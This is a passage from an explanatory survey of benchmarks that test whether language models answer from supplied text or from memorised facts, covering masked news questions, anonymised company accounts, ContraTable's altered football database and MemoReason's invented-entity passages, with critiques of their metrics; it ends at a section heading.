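| Answer | Oisin Tymon | ent193 |

They also reshuffled the markers every time a model saw an item. If ent212 had always stood for Clarkson, a model could have learned facts about ent212 during training, just as it could have about his name.

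Hermann and colleagues concluded that a model now had to use the article, and that scores on the masked questions truly measure reading comprehension. The first claim holds up well, even for a current model that would recognise the Clarkson story, because the correct answer is "ent193" and the model can't connect that marker with Tymon until it finds the marker in the article.

The claim about comprehension doesn't follow, because a model can use an article without understanding much of it. The articles mention about 26 entities on average, so a random guess would be right roughly 4% of the time. But the most frequently mentioned entity is the answer to 30.5% of the CNN questions and 25.6% of the *Daily Mail* ones. Masking the names doesn't change how often an article mentions each entity.

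### How much reading the masked questions need

In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) built a classifier that ranks the entities in an article by eight kinds of simple feature, including how often an entity occurs, where it first occurs, and whether the words next to it match the words next to the blank in the question. The classifier answered 67.9% of the CNN test questions correctly, while the best of Hermann and colleagues' neural networks answered 63.8%. Chen, Bolton and Manning's modified version of one of those networks reached 73.6%.

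They also read 100 of the CNN questions and sorted them by what it takes to answer them:

| What the question needs | Questions | Classifier right | Neural network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the words around the blank | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Following a partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanswerable because the software mixed up entities | 8 | 4 | 3 |
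| Ambiguous or too hard for a person | 17 | 2 | 1 |

Only two questions required information from more than one sentence. The neural network correctly answered 70 of the 75 questions in the first four rows, so it had little room to improve on this dataset. But these results mostly showed that it could match single sentences.

Chen, Bolton and Manning attribute most of the remaining 25 questions to how the dataset was prepared. In one, the software gave the same fraternity two markers, so the question is about a cancelled show for ent280 but the article mentions only a cancelled show for ent249. Another question asks which plane crash people had blamed on pilot error and snow, and the article describes a small aircraft carrying three people, whose names are all replaced by markers. The details fit the 1959 crash that killed Buddy Holly. A reader who recognises it has a good idea of the missing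 name, but other readers may have no way to choose. Masking made this question much harder without fully hiding what it was about.

### Company accounts without names or dates

In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a company's balance sheet and income statement and asked whether its earnings would rise or fall the following year. To mask the statements, they omitted the company's name, put all statements into one format, and labelled the years t, t−1 and so on. The full sample has 150,678 pairs of statements from 15,401 companies between 1968 and 2021.

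This task is prediction from a table, not table question answering. The answer isn't in the table, so even a model that read every figure correctly would often be wrong. Memory is a concern here too, since a model that recognised the company and year might remember what happened next. Finance researchers call this look-ahead bias. It is a bigger threat here than in the news questions because the answer is "increase" or "decrease" instead of a marker, so a model that recognised the company could answer without analysing the figures.

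For 39,533 of the cases, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev could compare GPT-4 with professional analysts:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assume that last year's direction continues | 49.11% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 52.33% |
| Analysts, within a month of the last results | 52.71% |
| Always answer "increase" | 56.3% |
| GPT-4, prompt with steps for analysing trends and ratios | 60.35% |

Kim and colleagues don't include an "always increase" baseline in their comparison, but it would have been right in 56.3% of these cases, because earnings rose that often. GPT-4 beat the analysts by almost 8 percentage points but this baseline by only 4. A preference for the more common answer doesn't explain GPT-4's accuracy, though, because it predicted an increase 55.5% of the time, and random guesses in that proportion would be right only about 51% of the time.

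The European finance forum SUERF has temporarily withdrawn a policy brief by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev on the same subject. Its notice gives no reason except that the author requested the withdrawal to revise the brief.

### Could GPT-4 identify the companies?

To test whether GPT-4 could identify the company and year from masked cases, Kim and colleagues gave it 10,000 of them and asked for the ten most likely company names and the most likely year, requiring a guess every time. The correct name was among the ten in 0.07% of cases, about seven in all. Ten random picks from the 15,401 companies would include the correct name about as often (0.065%). GPT-4 nearly always listed the same ten famous companies, including Tesla, Facebook and Amazon.

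GPT-4 got the year right 2.95% of the time. That is better than picking one of the 54 years at random (1.85%), but it answered 2020 or 2021 in 96% of cases, and recent years are more common in the data. Kim and colleagues calculate that guesses with this distribution would be right 3.3% of the time by chance, so GPT-4 showed no sign of recognising the year.

They repeated the test on 500 cases with the step-by-step prompt from the main experiment, which matters because reasoning about the figures might help a model recognise them. The scores were again very low, but the 0.09% they report for names can't be a share of 500 cases, since one correct answer would be 0.2%.

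A model might also remember something useful about a set of figures without being able to name the company. The better evidence against this comes from GPT-4's forecasts of 2023 earnings, because companies published those earnings after its training data ended. GPT-4 scored 58.96%, compared with an average of 58.01% over the previous ten years. A small neural network that Kim and colleagues trained on past accounts alone scored 59.10%. OpenAI later gave its newest version of the model a cutoff of December 2023, by which time many companies would have reported most of the year's results. Kim and colleagues therefore reran the test on an older version with a confirmed cutoff of April 2023 and got similar results.

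GPT-4's accuracy was lowest for 2008 (51.1%), 2009 (48.9%) and 2020 (50.3%). A model that recognised those years should have done unusually well, because it could have used its knowledge of the financial crisis or the pandemic. Together with the earlier results, this makes memory an unlikely explanation for the 60%. These results are for GPT-4 Turbo, though, and a current model may have memorised many more company accounts, so anyone repeating the forecast with one would need to repeat the identity test too.

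### Values that reveal the name

Financial statements in a standard format are unusually easy to anonymise. Kim and colleagues note that an earlier test by Sarkar and Vafa had a different result. It used anonymised text from companies, and the model could make informed guesses. Deleting a company's name is often not enough to disguise it when the text discusses its products and rivals.

A prompt made up mostly of numbers can also reveal a company. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), a study of look-ahead bias in simulated trading, tests masking that replaces "Tesla" with "[company 1]" and its stock symbol with "[ticker 1]". The prompt still gives the date, a summary of the share's recent price movements, and the portfolio's cash, number of shares and total value. If a portfolio worth $22,500 consists of $10,000 in cash and 50 shares, the price must be $250 a share. A model that has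 memorised share prices could use the price and date to narrow down the candidates, then use the other figures to choose among them.

Telling a model not to use what it knows is easier than masking but less reliable. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites Sarkar and Vafa's finding that instructing a model to use only information from before a given date did not fully remove look-ahead bias.

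One remedy for accounts would be to hide the company's size by dividing every amount by its total assets or sales. Many news stories may report its exact revenue, but probably not its inventory as a share of assets. Scaling may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Kim and colleagues gave their neural network figures scaled in this way, along with a few growth rates, it scored 60.12% on the full sample, close to GPT-4's 60.31%. Scaling would not work for the office table, because its lookup question can only be answered with the actual number of staff.

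### Information lost with the name

Hiding more of the text also removes information that a competent reader would use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company laying off 10,000 people. This is bad news from a struggling retailer but may be good news from a profitable technology company that is cutting costs. After masking, both announcements become "FIRM.1 announced it will lay off NUMBER.1 employees."

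To measure the loss, they had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate the risk that S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within a year. All the transcripts in the main test were from after the model's training cutoff, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes. The original transcripts still gave better predictions than the masked ones, whether software had replaced the names and numbers with placeholders or a language model had also paraphrased the text.

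Their explanation starts with a simple equation. Let $R$ be the model's risk score for the original text and $A$ its score for the masked text, both on a standardised scale. Then

$$A = \rho R + u,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores and $u$ is the part of the masked score that is unrelated to the original. If the masked score contains no information about the outcome that the original lacks, its slope in a regression is $\rho$ times the original's, and it explains $\rho^2$ times as much of the variation. With a correlation of 0.8, for instance, masking would reduce the explained variation by 36%.

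The results for downgrades fit this condition. When Wu and colleagues put both of GPT-4o-mini's scores into one regression, the original score remained a strong predictor and the masked score added nothing significant. The results for stock returns fit less well, because the masked score still helped a little. One possible reason is that combining two imperfect readings of the same document gives a better prediction than using one.

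They then restored one kind of detail at a time. Numbers and the names of companies and people recovered much more of the original score than places or other details did. This makes tables difficult to mask, because the most informative figures can also identify the company.

GPT-4o-mini also read the remaining text differently. The researchers asked it to assess ten credit-risk factors and quote its evidence for each. They attribute about 41% of the lost predictive power to cases where the evidence had disappeared or the model quoted a different passage, and the other 59% to cases where it quoted the same passage but assessed the risk differently.

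Wu and colleagues also tested for look-ahead bias in transcripts from the year before the model's training cutoff in October 2023 and found little sign of it. That test is weaker than it looks because the forecasts covered the twelve months after each call, so on average the model could have known about only half of the forecast period. For a call in August 2023, about ten of the twelve months came after the cutoff.

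### Interpreting the change in score

These two failures affect the score in opposite ways. Suppose that names raise a model's score by $m$ points because they help it recall memorised answers, and by $k$ points because they supply useful context. If the model re-identifies a share $r$ of the masked items and does as well on those as it did with the names, masking lowers its score by

$$(1-r)(m+k).$$

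Some invented cases show how easily the results could mislead:

| Situation | $m$ | $k$ | $r$ | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model had memorised answers, and masking hid the names | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| The names only supplied context | 0 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| The model had memorised answers and recognised every item | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| The names made no difference | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

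A drop of 10 points could therefore come entirely from memory or entirely from lost context. Testing on documents from after the training cutoff can distinguish the two, because $m$ is then zero, so any drop must come from lost context. An unchanged score is good evidence that the model didn't rely on memorised answers only if a separate test has shown that it couldn't recognise the masked items.

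According to Wu and colleagues, Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference between the original and masked scores as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. Wu and colleagues object that some of the difference may come from lost information, which would make the bound too loose. A more serious problem is that the bias can exceed the supposed bound when the model re-identifies masked items. By the formula, if memorised answers are worth 10 points and the model recognises 80% of the masked items, the score drops by only 2 points, although the bias is 10. This may be common, since Wu and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues showing that models can often reconstruct names and dates in masked text.

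The re-identification test is easy to run on a table benchmark. The researcher gives the model each masked table, asks it to name "Country A" or "Company 1", and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common names. Scoring the unrecognised tables separately would give a better estimate of how well the model performs without memorised answers, but the estimate would apply mainly to obscure tables, since famous ones are the easiest to recognise.

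## ContraTable: tables with changed facts

Fact substitution changes the facts but keeps the names that masking removes. Researchers tried it on text passages before applying it to databases.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that came with a passage containing the answer and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, usually of the same type. In one example, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. When asked who the US fought in the First World War, their model still answered "Germany", although the correct answer based on the edited passage was "Taiwan".

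The test included only questions that a model had answered correctly before the change. After training on Natural Questions, a large question-answering dataset, T5, a network trained to write answers, rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, so usually at least 30% of its answers were neither, and many of these did not appear in the passage.

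Longpre and colleagues summarise the first two kinds of answer in a memorisation ratio, the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers. The ratio excludes all other answers. A model that gave 20 original, 50 substitute and 30 other answers would have a ratio of 20/70, or 29%, although its accuracy had fallen by 50 points.

On questions whose answers were in T5's training set, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The ratio also depends on how a model is trained. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a ratio below 4% on Natural Questions for a model trained with several passages per question.

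As a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with other names for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", so the passage and the model's memory still agreed. T5 gave neither name at least 15% of the time. Strict exact-match scoring caused some of these errors, but changing a passage can evidently lower a score even when no facts conflict.

### Two versions of a football database

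ContraTable, the benchmark in *The Table Says Otherwise*, applies the idea to a relational database, meaning a set of tables linked by shared identifiers. Its builders worked as follows:

1. They took public data from the football site Transfermarkt on more than 37,000 players and 400 clubs, and concentrated on transfers from 2023 to 2025.
2. They made a second version with different capitals and continents for countries, different countries, leagues and stadiums for clubs, and different citizenships, birth details, heights and preferred feet for players.
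3. They swapped names and categories in chains, so that each value moved to another row and none stayed where it was. Heights and dates changed by small amounts. The identifiers, the data types and the records of transfers and matches did not change.
4. GPT-5.5 drafted question templates, which the researchers edited. A program then filled in each template once for each database, computed the answer and found the rows that supported it.
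5. Each model received the question and excerpts from the relevant tables, always including the rows it needed. The prompt told it to use only those tables and to give a short answer with a brief explanation.
6. GPT-4o compared the answer and the explanation with the reference answer and its supporting rows, and marked the whole response right or wrong.

This produced 214 question pairs. The 61 pairs at Level 1 need one row of one table. The 79 at Level 2 need a join, which means following an identifier from one table to another. The 74 at Level 3 also require the model to work out which rows matter, for instance by finding a player's last transfer before a given date.

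### One lookup and one join

The four countries from the office table are enough to show how the questions work. A chain swap of their capitals might give:

| Country | Original capital | Altered capital |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tokyo | Oslo |
| Norway | Oslo | Nairobi |
| Kenya | Nairobi | Lima |
| Peru | Lima | Tokyo |

*The Table Says Otherwise* includes a Level 1 template for questions about the capital city listed for a given country. For Japan, the answer is Tokyo in the original database and Oslo in the altered one.

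A Level 2 template asks for the capital of a player's country of citizenship. Suppose an invented player called Mori is Japanese in the original database and Kenyan in the altered one. The model has to find Mori's country in the player table and then look up that country's capital. It could get either fact from the table or from memory, so the altered database has four possible outcomes:

| Mori's citizenship | Capital of that country | Answer |
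|---|---|---|
| Kenya, from the table | From the table | Lima (correct) |
| Kenya, from the table | From memory | Nairobi |
| Japan, from memory | From the table | Oslo |
| Japan, from memory | From memory | Tokyo |

In the original database, all four routes lead to Tokyo, but each wrong answer in the altered one points to a different mistake.

### Scores by level

The researchers tested ten models, none of them a frontier model. For six of them, the counterfactual gap in percentage points and the overall accuracy in percent were:

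| Model | Gap, Level 1 | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 3 | Original, overall | Altered, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | −1.64 | 6.33 | 5.41 | 95.79 | 92.06 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0 | 10.13 | 18.92 | 90.19 | 79.91 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.64 | 20.25 | 10.81 | 84.11 | 72.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −1.64 | 20.25 | 14.86 | 82.24 | 70.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.67 | 43.04 | 9.46 | 68.22 | 43.46 |
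| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.39 | −1.27 | 0 | 5.14 | 0.93 |

A small gap does not necessarily mean that a model is faithful to the table. Llama-3.1-8B (last row), which was not trained to follow instructions, has an overall gap of 4.2 points, about the same as Gemini's 3.7, because it answered hardly any questions correctly even before the facts were changed.

From lookups to joins, the gap grew for seven of the ten models, but from joins to Level 3 it shrank for seven of the ten. The conclusion in *The Table Says Otherwise* that the gap grows as questions need more reasoning is therefore true only of the first step. GPT-5.4-Mini is unusual because its gap rose by a large amount at both steps. The researchers point out that weaker models have less room to fall on hard questions. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 34 of its 62 correct answers at Level 2 and only 7 of 30 at Level 3, so the smaller number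 of correct answers isn't the whole explanation.

Level 3 may be partly guessable. Its published example is a yes-or-no question about whether a player's club was on the same continent as the player's country of citizenship on a given date. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the smallest of the Llama models, scored 28% at Level 3 on the original database but only 10% on joins, which are supposed to be easier. Guessing would work about as well after the facts were changed, so it would narrow the gap between scores on the original and changed databases, although GPT-4o should have rejected lucky guesses with bad explanations.

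The samples are also small. Each Level 3 question is worth 1.35 points, so GPT-5.4-Mini's 18.92-point gap is a net loss of 14 correct answers. Its net loss across all three levels is 22, which would be unlikely by chance however many individual answers changed in each direction. Gemini's overall net loss is eight. Its scores are consistent with 9 answers lost and 1 gained, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. But they are also consistent with 17 lost and 9 gained, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time.

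### Did the models fall back on memory?

The researchers' explanation is that models fall back on familiar facts when the reasoning gets harder. They read the models' explanations for answers that had changed, and report that many cited real-world knowledge instead of the altered values. This is the best evidence in the paper, but they don't say how many explanations did this. They also leave two obvious checks to future work: a no-table baseline, and a count of wrong answers that match the original fact.

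Even if memory causes the gap, it could do so in two ways. A model might find the right value in the table but replace it with one from memory. Or it might fail to work out the answer from the table and answer from memory instead. In the second case, memory raises the score on the original tables without lowering the score on the altered ones.

To see how this works, let $t$ be the share of questions that a model can work out from the tables, and suppose it is the same for both databases. When the model can't work out the answer, it recalls the real fact with probability $k$. Its scores are then

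$$a_{\text{original}} = t + (1-t)k, \qquad a_{\text{altered}} = t,$$

and the gap is $(1-t)k$. As the questions get harder, $t$ falls and the gap grows, even though the model never prefers its memory to a value it has found.

GPT-5.4-Mini's scores fit this account fairly well. It got 12 of the 79 altered joins wrong and had 8 more correct answers on the originals. That gap would require it to recall the answers to two thirds of the joins it couldn't work out. At Level 3, it would have to recall 14 out of 31, or 45%. Those rates are plausible for well-known players and countries, and a no-table baseline would help check them.

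The difference matters for using such a model on private data. A model that fills in answers from memory will fail on private tables about as often as on the altered ones, because it has memorized no facts about them, but a model that overrides the table with memorized facts should do better there, because it has none that conflict with the table.

### Other sources of the gap

It isn't clear whether both questions in a pair are about the same country, club or player. The longer version of *The Table Says Otherwise* states that the program used the same random seed for both databases but derived the names in the two questions independently. The same seed picks the same row only if the program draws from the same list each time. If a template needs a club from a particular country, for example, swapping the clubs' countries changes that list. Different names wouldn't necessarily make the altered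 questions harder, but if they happened to, all ten models would have been affected, because they answered the same set.

Joins can also contain more changed facts than lookups. Mori's question involves two, the citizenship and the capital. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 78% of its correct answers on lookups. If it followed each changed cell 78% of the time, it would keep about 60% on questions with two changed cells. It kept 45% on joins. The extra changed facts may therefore account for much of the larger gap on joins, but probably not all.

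The altered facts may also contradict one another. The researchers changed linked fields together, giving country names and country codes as an example, but they don't state whether they changed a club's league along with its country. If they didn't, the altered database could place a club in Peru and in the Norwegian league, and a model that inferred the country from the league would give an answer that differs from the reference answer.

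On yes-or-no questions, the swaps can change how often each answer is correct. If most players in the real data play on the continent where they hold citizenship, "yes" is a good guess for the continent question, but it may be a poor guess after the swaps. A model that tends to answer "yes" would then score lower even if it recalled nothing about any particular player.

The grader is another possible source of error. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models grade answers against a reference that contradicts their knowledge. They replaced reference answers in four question-answering datasets with wrong ones, and asked each model to accept responses that matched the new reference and reject the rest. GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by between 8 and 49 points, depending on the dataset and the kind of replacement. Across the models, the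 most common error was rejecting a response that matched the reference.

GPT-4o is in this position when it grades answers from ContraTable's altered database, and rejecting correct ones would make the gap look larger than it is. The lookups suggest that this wasn't a serious problem, since GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini both scored 100% on the altered ones, which means GPT-4o accepted all 122 of those responses. GPT-4o also had the supporting rows, which Lee and colleagues did not provide, and the ContraTable researchers revised its instructions after checking samples by hand. Still, explanations at the higher levels are harder to grade. A model might answer "Oslo" and add that Japan's real capital is Tokyo, and GPT-4o could treat that as a contradiction. Using a program to compare the short answers with the reference would show how much this matters. So would using a different judge, such as GPT-5,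 which lost at most 3 points in the same tests.

### Separating recall from confusion

A changed table might also lower a model's score by disrupting its reasoning. The contradiction between "Japan" and "Oslo" could lead to an answer that is neither Oslo nor Tokyo, as often happened with T5. To distinguish this from the two kinds of recall, it would help to measure the model's score on a third database, with the same structure but invented countries, clubs and players, and to check what kind of mistakes it makes on the altered database.

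| What causes the gap | Score with invented names | Wrong answers on the altered database |
|---|---|---|
| Memory fills in after a failed reading | About the same as the altered score | Often the real fact |
| Memory overrides a successful reading | Higher than the altered score | Often the real fact |
| Contradictions disrupt the reading | Higher than the altered score | Usually something else |

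Counting the answers that match the original fact, as the MemoReason benchmark does for text passages, needs care with ContraTable because a chain swap leaves every old value somewhere in the column. In the four-country example, a model that picks one of the wrong rows at random when asked about Japan will answer "Tokyo" a third of the time, because Tokyo is now in Peru's row. Yes-or-no questions can't be used for this count, because if the right answer changes from "yes" to "no", every wrong answer matches the original, whatever caused the error.

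A no-table baseline is also necessary, because a model can't revert to a fact it never learned, and it may not have learned the preferred foot of a reserve goalkeeper. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that a low memorisation ratio may mean only that the model hadn't learned the original answer. Researchers could ask each question without the tables to find which facts the model can recall, then compare the gap on those facts with the gap on the others. If a large gap remained on facts the model couldn't recall, recall couldn't explain it.

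Another approach is to hide the values. Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning*, built a benchmark called TempTabQA-C from Wikipedia's tables of athletes' medals, with original and altered facts. In one condition, the model saw the table and reasoned step by step. In another, it saw only the names and types of the columns and wrote a query in the database language SQL, which a program then ran. Exact-match scores in percent:

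| Model and method | Original | Altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reads the table | 69.90 | 48.50 | 21.40 |
| GPT-4o, writes a query | 71.63 | 68.67 | 2.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads the table | 66.46 | 55.75 | 10.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes a query | 65.29 | 65.13 | 0.16 |

No language model judged the answers, so a biased grader can't explain these gaps. The questions were not matched pairs (578 were about original facts and 699 about altered ones), but the small gaps for queries suggest that the two sets were about equally difficult. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the large gaps to memorised knowledge. However, hiding the values from a model prevents confusion as well as recall, so the comparison doesn't separate the two.

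The comparison between reasoning in words and writing code is more suggestive. When GPT-4o read the table and wrote a Python program to compute the answer, it scored 56.40% on the original facts and 47.07% on the altered ones. When it reasoned in words, it scored 13.5 points higher on the original facts but only 1.4 points higher on the altered ones. If reasoning in words gives a model more opportunity than code to use remembered facts, we would expect this pattern from a model that relies partly on memory.

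### Recall and confusion in data cleaning

The work closest to the full set of tests is in data cleaning, where a model finds and corrects errors in a table. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models on real tables and on copies with invented names. One table of films had 190 rows that gave the year as a range of three years, such as "2014 2015 2016", and the middle year was correct in 167 of them.

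With the real titles and names, DeepSeek-V4-Pro restored the right year in 173 of the 190 rows. With names invented from English words, it got only 35 right, although the year cells were identical. The other three commercial models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, also fell from more than 170 to fewer than 50. Always choosing the middle year would have scored 88% on either version, so the models seem to have recalled release dates instead of finding this rule. DeepSeek got 183 out of 190 right on real films from outside the benchmark, which suggests that it relied on general knowledge of films rather than memorised benchmark rows.

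A drop like this could also come from unfamiliar names, which can be tested with a task that requires no outside knowledge. In a table of beers, some cells had the brewery's city and state run together, and the model only had to separate them. Seven of the eight models did not do significantly worse when the breweries and cities had names made of random syllables. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, which fell from 122 correct cities out of 127 to 82.

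Yang and colleagues also tested contradictions directly. They assigned the wrong directors to known films and counted how often a model changed them towards the real ones, separately from arbitrary edits. Under the ordinary cleaning prompt, the commercial models did so 68% to 100% of the time. That prompt asks for corrections and the directors were wrong, so this is hardly a failure. When the prompt told the models to rely on the evidence in the table, their rates ranged from 0% to 40%. Qwen2.5-14B, an older open-weight model, still made the change more than 60% of the time.

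That instruction is close to ContraTable's, which is to use only the tables provided. The director's name was already in the cell, so a failure to find it can't explain the changes. Some models override a table with memorized facts even when instructed not to, though at least one commercial model in the same test never did.

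## MemoReason: passages with invented entities

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaces the entities in text passages, rather than tables, with invented ones. A database that gives Oslo as the capital of Japan contradicts what a model has learned about Japan, but no model has memorised anything about an invented country such as Veldania, so a passage about it avoids this conflict. The paper uses 100 short texts on well-known subjects such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, most of them introductions to Wikipedia articles, with 12 questions about each. Every text has ten versions with invented people, places, organisations, dates and numbers, so each of the 1,200 questions has ten counterparts.

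### Rules for the replacements

Random replacements would make many texts incoherent. If a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, changing each number separately would break the sum. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted rules for each text to prevent this, and human annotators corrected them. A program then chose numbers that satisfied the rules. Sums and exact intervals still hold, dates and quantities stay in their original order, and new values stay close enough to the old ones to avoid implausible results, such as a lifespan of 800 years. The names of a country and its people also have to match.

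The same rules would work on the office table:

| Original row | Invented row | What the rules preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Tokyo, 85, 2004 | Veldania, Torrim, 91, 2002 | Largest and oldest office |
| Norway, Oslo, 60, 2008 | Orsenia, Kelvane, 57, 2006 | Second in both respects |
| Kenya, Nairobi, 40, 2011 | Bruntova, Dovrath, 44, 2012 | Third in both respects |
| Peru, Lima, 25, 2015 | Talquon, Despira, 28, 2014 | Smallest and newest office |
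| Total: 210 | Total: 220 | Sum of the four offices |

Without the sum rule, the new staff numbers might add up to 220 next to a stated total of 210. A model that added up the rows would then give a different answer from one that read the total, and a lower score might only reflect the contradiction. Because the order is kept, the largest office is still in the top row, so a model that always picks the top row will do as well as before. This kind of substitution makes memorised facts useless but doesn't remove shortcuts based on layout.

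Each text has four types of question: extractive (simple lookups), arithmetic, temporal and inference. The last three are the "reasoning" questions. Each type comes with three kinds of answer, which for the office table might be:

| Kind of answer | Question | Original answer | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | How many people work in the Lima (or Despira) office? | 25 | 28 |
| Invariant | How many offices does the company have? | 4 | 4 |
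| Refusal | Who manages the Tokyo (or Torrim) office? | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |

### Results for nine models

All nine models did significantly worse, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, on variant reasoning questions when the texts were invented. The maximum drop of 15.7% given in the paper's abstract is for one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on inference questions alone. In the table below, the first four columns of results cover all 1,200 questions, and the fifth covers the 300 variant reasoning questions.

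| Model | Real texts (%) | Invented texts (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio | Drop on variant reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 1.78 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 3.38 | 1.53 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 2.95 | 1.36 | 6.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 | 1.34 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08 | 86.34 | 2.74 | 1.25 | 6.5 |
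| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.34 | 1.11 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.37 | 1.06 | 6.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 1.28 | 8.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 2.83 | 1.09 | 7.8 |

The error ratio is the error rate on invented texts divided by the error rate on real ones. Claude's error rate was 4.33% on real texts and 7.70% on invented ones, a ratio of 1.78. On variant reasoning questions alone, the error rate more than tripled, from about 3% to 10.8%.

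Tighidet and colleagues also paired each answer about a real text with the answers about its ten invented counterparts, which gives the item-level results that MMTabQA lacks. From their figures, Claude was right only with the real text in about 5.3% of these pairs and only with the invented one in about 1.9%, which accounts for the 3.4-point gap. More reasoning didn't remove the gap for GPT-OSS 20B, where it was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at the two higher ones.

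The invariant questions use the same invented texts, but their answers don't change. On invariant reasoning questions, the models lost about 2 points on average, compared with 7 on variant ones. Only three of the nine models had a statistically significant drop.

The refusal questions show no consistent pattern. On those that involve reasoning, four models did better with invented texts and five did worse. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that models are more likely to answer without evidence when the names are familiar, though they acknowledge that it isn't statistically significant. Their reasoning is sensible, since a model may have learned who runs a real company and supply the name even if the text omits it, but the results hardly support it.

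### What a small gap can hide

As in ContraTable, a small gap can reflect poor performance. Llama has one of the smallest gaps in the table, but it ranks seventh of nine on the invented texts. The gap alone would make Llama look more robust than Claude, which got about a third as many questions wrong.

A small gap can also come from gains and losses that cancel out. Gemma has the smallest gap, at 1.34 points, yet it lost 6.5 points on variant reasoning questions. It made up some of that loss on the refusal questions, where it did about 2 points better with the invented texts. The overall gap is therefore a misleading measure of whether Gemma relies on familiar facts.

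The error ratio has the opposite bias. GPT-OSS 120B and Claude have almost the same gap, but Claude's ratio is higher because it made fewer errors to begin with. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct has a ratio of only 1.09 because it already got nearly a third of the questions wrong. This is why Tighidet and colleagues rank models by their accuracy on invented texts and report the other measures alongside it. The ranking table should probably also include separate gaps for variant, invariant and refusal questions.

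### The shortcut rate

If a model recalls a stored answer instead of reasoning, its wrong answers about an invented text should often match the original fact. The shortcut rate, which measures how often this happens on variant questions, was between 1.0% and 3.2% on reasoning questions for all nine models. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of failure, and that familiarity helps models in some less direct way.

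The reported rates fit a definition given in an appendix: the share of each question's wrong answers that match the original fact, averaged over all the questions, with a score of zero for any question the model never got wrong. The main text instead presents the rate as a share of failed answers. That can't be right, because Claude gave 41 wrong answers to the extractive questions, and 1.0% of 41 is less than half an answer.

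This average can be much lower than the original fact's share of all wrong answers. Claude's rate on reasoning questions was 2.01%, which across 300 questions is equivalent to about six questions on which every wrong answer was the original fact. If Claude got each of those six wrong only once, about 6 of its 325 wrong answers were original facts, or 2%. If it got all ten versions of each wrong, about 60 were, or 18%. The same calculation gives a lower maximum for every other model. So the original fact was never the most common type of wrong answer, but it may have made up considerably more than 3% of wrong answers.

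The bigger problem is that the rate only counts wrong answers about invented texts. In one published example, the question is how many years passed between the liberation of "Velanthor" and the formation of its "Sovereign Pact Stability Council". The text gives 1938 and 1949, so the answer is 11, but OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9. The passage appears to describe France, which was liberated in 1944 and founded its current republic in 1958, so the original answer would be 14. A model that misread the real passage might still answer 14 from what it knows about France, but nothing about Velanthor would lead it to that number.

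In ContraTable, too, a model could fall back on memory after failing to work out an answer from the source. The gap there was $(1-t)k$, where $t$ is the share of answers the model works out from the source and $k$ is its chance of recalling each remaining answer. In MemoReason, recall could cause the entire gap while the shortcut rate stayed close to zero.

For Claude, $1-t$ is 10.8% on the variant reasoning questions and the gap is 7.8 points, so $k$ would have to be about 72%. For Llama, which got 29.6% wrong, $k$ would have to be 22%. Claude plausibly knows more of these facts than Llama, a much smaller and older model, but 72% is high for questions that often require a calculation. Asking the original questions without the texts would help check this. Tighidet and colleagues chose famous subjects so that models would probably know the facts, but they don't report such a baseline.

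The refusal questions could provide another check. When a model answers one about a real text, the answer can't have come from that text. Counting how many of these answers are true would show how often the model uses its memory when real names are present. The paper doesn't report that count either.

### Keeping the real names

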